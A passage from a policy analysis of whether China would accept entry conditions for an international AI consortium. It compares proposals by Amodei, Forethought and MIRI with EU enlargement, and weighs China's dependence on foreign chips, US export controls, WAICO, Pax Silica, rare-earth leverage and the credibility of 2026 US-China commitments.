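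By June 2026 Amodei had made this proposal much more like EU enlargement. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Democracies would join first, followed by countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". The coalition would keep making membership more attractive and staying out less so, and Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join.

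The standards include common rules for testing AI and a rejection of "AI-powered tyranny". Members would need safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, where he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

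A Chinese government that accepted all this would lose much of its ability to watch and control its opponents. In 1994, China refused much smaller steps on political prisoners when its access to the American market was at stake. Amodei appears to expect such refusals, since he adds that the coalition would leave democracies well placed to contain and outcompete regimes that stay committed to repression. For China as it is now governed, the plan would probably amount to containment, with the offer to join left open.

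The case for getting ahead first is about bargaining power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and says democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. (The company would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.) A bigger lead makes China's own AI a poorer substitute for the coalition's, which lowers *A* relative to *B*.

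Britain's entry to the EEC gives this some support, because Britain accepted a farm policy that the six members had settled without it. But the members were not trying to hold Britain's economy back in the meantime. A coalition that had spent years denying China chips would have trouble convincing Beijing that it wanted to admit China. And if the coalition's lead were large enough to force China to agree, the coalition might decide that it no longer needed China's agreement.

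The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, takes a similar view of the order of events. Its *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that no effective safety agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear the consequences of cheating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that pressure is needed but thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States should instead use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

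Others doubt that the lead would do what its supporters want:

- AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China's progress, but expects China to have very powerful AI in the end anyway.
- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States really did gain an overwhelming advantage.
- Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* answers Amodei's June essay directly. If the risks are as large as he says, a coalition that covers only part of the world cannot manage them, and the institute wants a process at the United Nations instead.

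Amodei has since given more weight to dealing with China directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written after a summer in which AI had begun to speed up its own development, proposes three steps for slowing down. Companies would let in outside evaluators, democracies would coordinate with each other, and then they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with careful attention to checking compliance. Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

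*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restates the last step as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also welcomes the incident hotline that the two governments agreed to around the time of their September summit. Under this proposal, China would cooperate without becoming a member. It would not have to meet the coalition's political standards to take part, and it would not get the chips.

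### The United States and China as joint founders

Scher and colleagues think any useful agreement needs both the United States and China. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. One condition they suggest for lifting the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, so the club could eventually become a consortium that builds AI.

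The main restrictions are far tighter than Forethought's:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and DeepSeek-R1 would have broken it.
- Training runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Governments must move all sizeable groups of AI chips to registered sites within 120 days. The threshold is 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
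- Governments must also stop research into better ways of training general AI.

At the start, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. They would decide by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body, whose decisions they could veto. They could also amend the treaty for every other party. Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips. As a last resort, any party could use cyberattacks or military force against a country trying to build superintelligence. The conditions of entry would thus apply to everyone except the two founders, and China would help to enforce them.

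Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, without formally joining, declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has not joined either.

The draft also tries to stop members from using withdrawal as a threat, as Britain did in 1974. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This would be hard to enforce on either founder, but a government that took it seriously would think much harder about joining.

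Joint founding fits Russia's record, since the Russian government accepted outside rules more readily from bodies that gave it an equal seat. It would require a large concession from the United States, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also concede that neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

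A more specific objection is that parity gives China a veto. Forethought prefers its own plan to a UN-led project partly because its plan would involve fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of the deadlocks that occur in the Security Council. A council of two could deadlock just as easily. China has already used its veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep India out.

The harm a veto does depends on what happens when the members disagree. In the MIRI draft the existing ban stays in force, so China could not relax it alone but could block a stricter limit. Blocking one matters because better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years despite the ban on research, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that now takes 27 times as much compute. The head of the technical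 body could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments agreed to it.

China could apparently also block a formal finding that it had broken the rules, since the council decides by consensus. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence and its right to act alone, much as it would without a council.

A veto would be more damaging in a project building AI. Deadlock could stop the members from releasing a useful model or fixing a dangerous one, and the country with the data centres would be tempted to go ahead anyway.

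### China's objection to exclusive groups

The Chinese government objects in principle to clubs of this kind. In November 2026, after the United States and nine other members of the Pax Silica supply-chain group signed a new declaration, the Foreign Ministry repeated its position that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports the ministry's statement. It also argues that taking part in AI governance should not be a privilege granted by a handful of countries, and that China will not give up control over critical technologies.

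Both Amodei's coalition and Forethought's plan conflict with this position. In each, a few countries would decide who takes part, and Forethought would also have China give up control over its most advanced training. Taken literally, the objection to exclusive clubs also rules out a council of two, but China might find that exclusivity easier to overlook. It belongs to several bodies that give it a privileged position, including the Security Council, and it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group without complaining that the group was selective.

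The statement is therefore better evidence that China would reject a junior place than that it would insist on a body open to everyone. It may also be partly a bargaining position. In the 1990s Chinese officials disliked the WTO's unequal terms and signed them anyway, but they had no comparable alternative then, and China has now been promoting an AI organisation of its own.

### How the demands compare with the EU's

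| | What the newcomer must do | Who writes the rules | Its power once inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, eastern applicants | Adopt all EU law and meet standards on democracy and minority rights | Existing members | A full vote, and a veto on the largest decisions |
| Forethought's plan | Give up unapproved training above 10²⁷ operations and buy shares | Nine founders | Votes in proportion to shares, with no veto |
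| Amodei's coalition | Accept common safety rules and reject AI-powered repression | Democracies | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | Give up training above 10²⁴ operations and admit inspectors | The United States and China | A veto |

Like the EU, Amodei's coalition would set conditions on how a government treats its own people. Governments from Slovakia to Turkey refused such conditions when meeting them threatened their hold on power. Amodei does not ask members to stop training frontier models.

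The other two plans largely leave China's political system alone, although Forethought's draft includes a brief promise not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil". If the promise bound China as a member, the government would have to change how it uses AI in places such as Xinjiang, where the police rely on facial recognition and mass surveillance.

Forethought and MIRI want China to give up, at least above some limit, the capacity that makes it a peer. This has no real equivalent in EU enlargement. Estonia, for example, had no rival single market to close down before it joined. If China stopped training at the frontier, its alternative to membership would get worse every year that others continued, and it would have less bargaining power in any later dispute. MIRI's draft removes much of that problem because the United States would stop too. Under Forethought's plan, the American-led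 project would continue, with larger training runs than before.

The EU also gave new members more power than Forethought's plan would give China. Even Estonia can veto a change to the EU's treaties, whereas China would have no such power.

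## Whether the consortium would have something China cannot obtain alone

The three proposals differ first over how much China needs other countries' AI, which is the *B* − *A* term in the compliance formula. Forethought's plan works only if access to an American-led project is worth much more to China than carrying on alone. Amodei expects a growing lead over China to create that need. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company could catch up within months if the United States stopped, so they would bring China in as an equal.

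The usual measures of China's dependence differ widely. China is far behind in chips, some months behind in models, and hardly behind in talent.

### Chips and the machines that make them

China's weakest point is chip manufacturing. The most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one.

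The result is a large shortfall in output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

A comparison of two companies leaves out China's other chip designers, as well as the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. It is also a poor guide to what engineers can do by wiring many weaker chips together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, launched in 2025, links 384 processors and outperforms a contemporary Nvidia system with 72, though it uses about four times as much electricity. China builds power plants quickly enough to supply the extra electricity.

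### Shares of the world's computing power

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese companies that hold restricted chips have good reason to hide them. Epoch also counted machines by where they are located rather than who uses them, so a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share.

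Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If China's supply only doubled each year, its share of new capacity would fall by a fifth annually, but Chinese developers would still have four times as much new capacity after two years. China's substitute for the consortium can therefore improve even while its relative position worsens.

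Much of the disagreement about leverage is about which of these trends matters. A government that wants AI to run factories and hospitals needs a certain amount of computing power, however much its rival has, while one that fears losing a military contest needs nearly as much as its rival. China's leaders probably care about both, so they could be satisfied with their own AI for most purposes and still feel militarily vulnerable.

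### The gap between models

The leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The best models score about 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent lead is roughly 40 points. On Arena's scale, that means people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

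This lead is narrow, but Arena mostly tests short exchanges. Two models that write equally pleasing answers can differ a lot in whether they can finish a week of engineering work. The result is also from March, and the field changes quickly.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares models that anyone can download and run. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among them on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese models of this kind are some months behind the strongest American models on sale. Public comparisons understate the gap because the leading American companies have stronger, unreleased models. A consortium's best model might never appear in such a ranking either.

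Many customers care more about price than about a lag of some months. Tao reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A business that processes millions of invoices may well prefer the cheaper model, and a government choosing what its own industry should use may too.

### Researchers

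Skilled researchers are the least promising thing for a consortium to offer China. The think tank MacroPolo tracked where researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 had studied and where they worked. Among roughly the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China.

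These figures are old, and they miss people in companies that no longer publish their best work. The balance has probably moved further towards China. In a 2025 study of DeepSeek's research papers, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work. Headcounts are also less informative than they were, since AI now writes most of the leading companies' code.

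### Why the lead may lose its value

The argument that American leverage is shrinking starts with China's progress in building chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. If they are right, the consortium's control over the most important machine would last a few more years. Getting from a first working chip to cheap mass production would take longer.

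Methods spread much faster than machines because researchers publish, change jobs and take apart each other's open models. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Recent training runs have also been smaller than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is under a tenth of the limit in Forethought's plan. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.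 Chinese companies almost certainly have that much computing power between them, though perhaps not in one place. If they knew everything Anthropic knows, a shortage of chips alone would not stop them from training a comparable model.

The Chinese government may not want more American chips enough to give up an independent AI programme for them. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia models still on sale to them, according to the Financial Times. The government may have wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, but it still turned down chips that Chinese companies could have bought.

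### Why the lead could grow

Kaplan's figures also support the opposite case. He attributes most recent gains to better methods, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find those methods by running many experiments, most of which fail. A Chinese company could have enough compute for the final training run but not for the experiments that led to it.

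The number of experiments matters more as AI takes over research. A company whose models can design and run experiments is limited mainly by how many chips it can give them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR used OpenAI's records to calculate that its base models' error in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The records show that progress at a leading company can speed up sharply, though they do not prove that AI-assisted research caused the acceleration.

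If progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger lag in ability. The table shows how many times as much compute as the leader a follower would need to match it, for different lags and speeds of progress. It assumes that at the recent pace, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Follower's lag | At the recent pace | At twice the pace | At three times the pace |
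| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |

At the recent pace of AI progress, a country six months behind can nearly keep up by using twice as many chips as the leader. At three times that pace, it would need five times as many, and China has fewer. Chinese companies could also use AI to speed up their research, but with weaker models and less computing power. They would also find distillation harder if American companies kept their best models for internal use.

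The most plausible benefit that China couldn't obtain alone is a very large supply of computing power, along with any models it makes possible. Access to today's commercial models is worth much less to China because its own are nearly as good. This combined benefit could be very large if AI research accelerates and fairly small if it slows down, and the consortium would have to make its offer before anyone knew which would happen.

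Other countries' restraint is one benefit China could never build for itself. Better Chinese chips would not stop the United States from racing ahead or using a powerful model against China. MIRI's proposal would give China an American halt, whereas Forethought's offers only a promise to respect China's sovereignty. This part of *B* could grow as Chinese AI improves, because a closer race is more dangerous for both sides.

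### The chip restrictions of November 2026

The United States has loosened as well as tightened its limits on selling chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, stopped presuming that it would refuse certain exports to China and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's newest. Every chip that China can buy without joining a consortium raises *A*, its outside option, so the United States was allowing the sale of part of what a consortium might later want to offer.

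In November the US government tightened the rules again, mainly to restrict rented computing. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could use them over the internet in other countries' data centres. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for chips abroad, but its guidance did not settle what happened when a Chinese company rented chips that another company owned.

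Megaspeed, a Singapore company, made the issue urgent. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it also provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a few days before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, a Chinese executive.

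Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the rule, which took effect on 19 November:

- **Rented computing.** Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
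- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because of the risk that they will end up in China. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.
- **Contract manufacturing.** Factories that make or package chips have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chip falls outside the restrictions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would take about five months to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

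A Chinese company could still rent several blocks of chips, each below the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that operators have linked to work as one, so separate blocks would be much more useful for answering customers' questions than for a single large training run. The rule's success depends partly on what exporters know about their customers, and owners of shell companies will try to hide this information.

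If the government enforces the rule, Chinese developers will probably lose much of their rented computing in 2027 and depend more on Chinese or smuggled chips. That lowers *A* for a while, but it also gives China's chipmakers guaranteed customers and its government another reason to subsidise them, much as exclusion from the International Space Station added to China's reasons for building its own station. Leverage from chips may therefore be strongest in the next few years.

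The same rule formally removed most of a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. The removed parts included a special export category for the trained parameters of AI models. The United States has therefore tightened its control of computing power while dropping one tool for controlling trained models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has an international organisation of its own to promote. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twelve founders are in Asia and ten are in Africa, and the others include Russia, Serbia, Belarus, Brazil, Venezuela and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he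 said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more governments that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post.

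WAICO is almost the opposite of a club with entry conditions. When China proposed it in 2025, a foreign ministry official said that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). China repeated in June 2026 that all parties were welcome (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The official summary of the agreement in the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and works by consultation and "shared benefits". It mentions no reforms required for joining and no limit on what members may build.

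WAICO's work is mostly about standards and access. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body for post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither that list nor the Chinese ministry's summary includes a common budget, a shared stock of chips or a joint project to train models. Xinhua values China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, but China would have those industries with or without WAICO.

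China's earlier groupings suggest that large sums are unlikely to follow soon. Ng (2026), in *Sino-centric Multilateralism*, describes them as informal, centred on summits, and modest in ambition and resources compared with the order the United States built. He wrote before the signing in Shanghai. WAICO already differs from these groupings in having a founding treaty and a headquarters, and it might later differ in funding too. Ng also thinks China's ties with its partners are deeper than Western governments recognise.

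For now WAICO adds little to China's ability to build frontier AI, because none of its other named members makes the most advanced chips or trains models near the frontier. It could still make staying outside the consortium more attractive to China by bringing users to Chinese models and spreading Chinese technical standards, which would help Chinese companies recover the cost of developing those models. China can also say that it already belongs to a global AI organisation as a founder and the host, and it would be awkward to set that status aside for a junior place in someone else's organisation.

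### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The American grouping, Pax Silica, is stronger where WAICO is weakest. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan is not a formal signatory but endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

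These members include nearly every supplier China would need to replace: the Netherlands for lithography, Japan for chipmaking materials and equipment, South Korea for memory, and Taiwan for manufacturing. Together, they could withhold far more than the United States could alone.

The members have made no such promise, and their founding declaration is non-binding. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results. He warns that it will fail to keep countries away from Chinese technology unless its partners see clear benefits. The sums under discussion are small compared with the cost of a large data centre. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bean puts the Panama request at $50 billion, which is surely an error, since the project is only a pilot.

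In November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the same ten. Some counts may differ because they omit the United States, or because Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to sign within days, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). Bureaucracy Times still counted ten on 3 December.

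The signatories intend to protect infrastructure, such as ports and communications networks, and sensitive technologies, including software, materials and manufacturing knowledge. They plan five working groups and promise to coordinate against economic coercion. The absence of the Netherlands from the first ten signatories matters more than the exact total, because the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines is based there. Some American senators want a law to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that the two countries do not fully do so now.

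Pax Silica also gives China no way to earn entry. It can deny China things, but it does not offer to supply them in return for reform. So a conditional club could be built on it, but it is not yet one.

The two groups overlap. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO and is also listed as a Pax Silica member in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Stanciuc reports that in August the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The same number of countries had signed an American-led statement on AI opportunity in June.

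If the consortium made countries choose between it and WAICO, a country that wants to build large data centres might leave WAICO, because it needs American chips. A country that mainly wants cheap models and training for its officials could get both from China without meeting anyone's conditions. WAICO would probably lose some members, but China would lose hardly any computing power.

### Rare earths and the Chinese market

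China can also harm the countries that exclude it, most powerfully by restricting supplies of rare earths. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China refined 91 per cent of the world's rare earths for magnets and made 94 per cent of the magnets, which are needed for cars, missiles and much factory equipment.

After China introduced its rare-earth export licences in April 2025, some car factories ran short of rare earths within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up the licences.

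That autumn, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in October, both sides suspended their new measures for a year. This was the second time in six months that China had used minerals to get relief from American technology restrictions. But the most important restrictions remained, and China still could not buy Nvidia's newest chips.

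China's market gives it a second kind of leverage. Nvidia earned about $17 billion there in the year to January 2025, 13 per cent of its sales, and China supplied more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Companies with that much to lose lobby their governments. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* openly threatens that the excluding countries' own companies will lose markets. American companies remain interested in China. Tao describes Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibiting at a Chinese technology summit in November, a month after Qualcomm and Huawei agreed to license each other's patents in AI and other fields.

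Both kinds of leverage weaken with use. Governments and carmakers began paying for mines and magnet factories outside China once they saw what a shortage could do, and several countries that joined Pax Silica in June, such as Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, have minerals to sell. Similarly, Nvidia has less business in China to protect because China is pressing its own companies to buy domestic chips. But new refineries take years to build, so China may keep most of its hold on rare earths for about as long as the United States keeps its lead in chips.

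This kind of counter-leverage does not improve China's AI, but it changes what the consortium's members can risk doing. China has only moderately good alternatives in AI, which in Kastner and colleagues' theory would limit its power to hold up an arrangement. Its control of minerals helps to compensate, because even members that could do without Chinese AI models would struggle without Chinese magnets.

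The November chip rule shows the strength and the limit of that position. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the Trump administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi.

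## Whether promises, threats and compliance would be believed

China might want a consortium's computing power but still refuse its conditions because it doubted that the members would deliver or expected them to let it in anyway. Turkey's reforms stalled after its politicians stopped believing in the offer of EU membership. To make the promise of admission credible, Forethought's proposal relies on a treaty that makes it hard to exclude a willing investor, and Amodei's relies on an offer that stays open for as long as necessary. MIRI's proposal needs no such promise because China would be a founding member.

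The members would also have to believe that China was complying. EU officials could check much of an applicant's progress by reading its laws and visiting its courts, but a consortium would have to find out what hundreds of thousands of chips were computing, and some of those chips might be in buildings it did not know about.

### Whether China could trust the offer

The Iran nuclear deal shows why an American promise to lift sanctions might not be believed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, in a deal that China helped to negotiate. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but in May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions. Barack Obama had not sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed two-thirds of the votes, so his successor could leave it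 without asking Congress.

An offer to China would face a similar risk at every presidential election. If each new president had a 70 per cent chance of keeping it, China would have only about an even chance (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) of receiving a reward due after two changes of president. A reward due within a year or two would mostly avoid this risk.

Trump has made his assurances personal. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Michelle Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Straits Times, 2026). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost the midterm elections.

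Congress can also block what a president promises, as it did when it barred NASA from working with China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Permanent status was the main thing the United States gave China for joining the WTO. One senator's bill is far from becoming law, but Chinese officials can see from it that a reward they earned 25 years ago is still open to challenge.

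Vetoes by individual members would matter less than they did for Turkey, at least under Forethought's plan, where exclusion takes a two-thirds vote. But admission would not deliver anything by itself, because chips and chipmaking machines need export licences from national governments. The Netherlands could vote for China's entry and then refuse to license any machines. For China, *p* is therefore the chance of getting the benefits, which could be much lower than the chance of being admitted.

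China has adapted to this uncertainty by delaying parts of what it promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says in the same AsiaOne article that China has learned to keep a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. China is on track to buy the soybeans it pledged for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth shipments are still far below their earlier level. The caution is understandable, but it gives American sceptics evidence that China does not keep its word.

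### Whether China could believe it would be kept out

The threat to withhold chips is more believable than Clinton's threat to withdraw trade status was. China has never had the most advanced lithography machines, so members only have to keep withholding them. The November chip restrictions took effect on the day Trump met Xi, which suggests that a friendly summit could not delay them even briefly.

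But the United States has weakened this threat before and may do so again. American policy on chips changed direction twice in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States does not want to separate the two economies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese planner could reasonably expect companies that want to sell in China to get the restrictions loosened again within a few years. The wider threat in Forethought's plan, an end to all AI-related trade, is harder to believe because China could respond by cutting off rare earth exports.

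A shared danger also weakens the threat to exclude China. If unsafe AI built in one country could harm everyone, the members most want China under their rules when it is most capable of breaking them. Keeping it out would then increase the danger the consortium exists to reduce, and Chinese leaders would know that. People who see AI mainly as a common danger can credibly promise to admit China but can hardly threaten to exclude it, while the reverse is true of people who see AI mainly as a race.

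The consortium could partly avoid this problem by making only some benefits conditional. Sharing accident warnings and safety methods with China protects the members, so a threat to withhold them would be weak. The members could withhold chips, profits and votes without adding much to the danger. Amodei's latest proposal divides the benefits in roughly this way.

The division would help only if China believed that compliance would affect the controls. In July 2026, as the two governments prepared for talks, Chinese state media and commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its restrictions further, according to Asia Times.

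### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments put two AI commitments in writing when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a White House fact sheet lists the same two items but uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Neither list limits the AI that either country may build.

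The commitments from Shenzhen two months later are much less solid.

| Commitment | Chinese account | American account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI dialogue (September) | In the published list | In the White House fact sheet |
| Incident channel (September) | In the published list | In the White House fact sheet |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Absent | Trump, in a television interview |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Only a general remark by Xi about human control of AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

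Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His position had moved a little since September, when he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he would not allow strong rules to control the technology.

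Bessent described the military pledge to CNBC the next day in two different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automated system that chose targets during a battle would break the first, broader promise, but might comply with the second if a general had ordered the attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

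In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two leaders agree only to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xi says the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the article does not present this as a joint commitment. The fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. So the Chinese government was willing to mention AI in its account but did not record an agreement on it. The joint declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued the same day has four points, none about AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

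In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi made a firmer commitment than the 2026 pledge when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrower and just as hard to verify, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so neither could later deny having made it.

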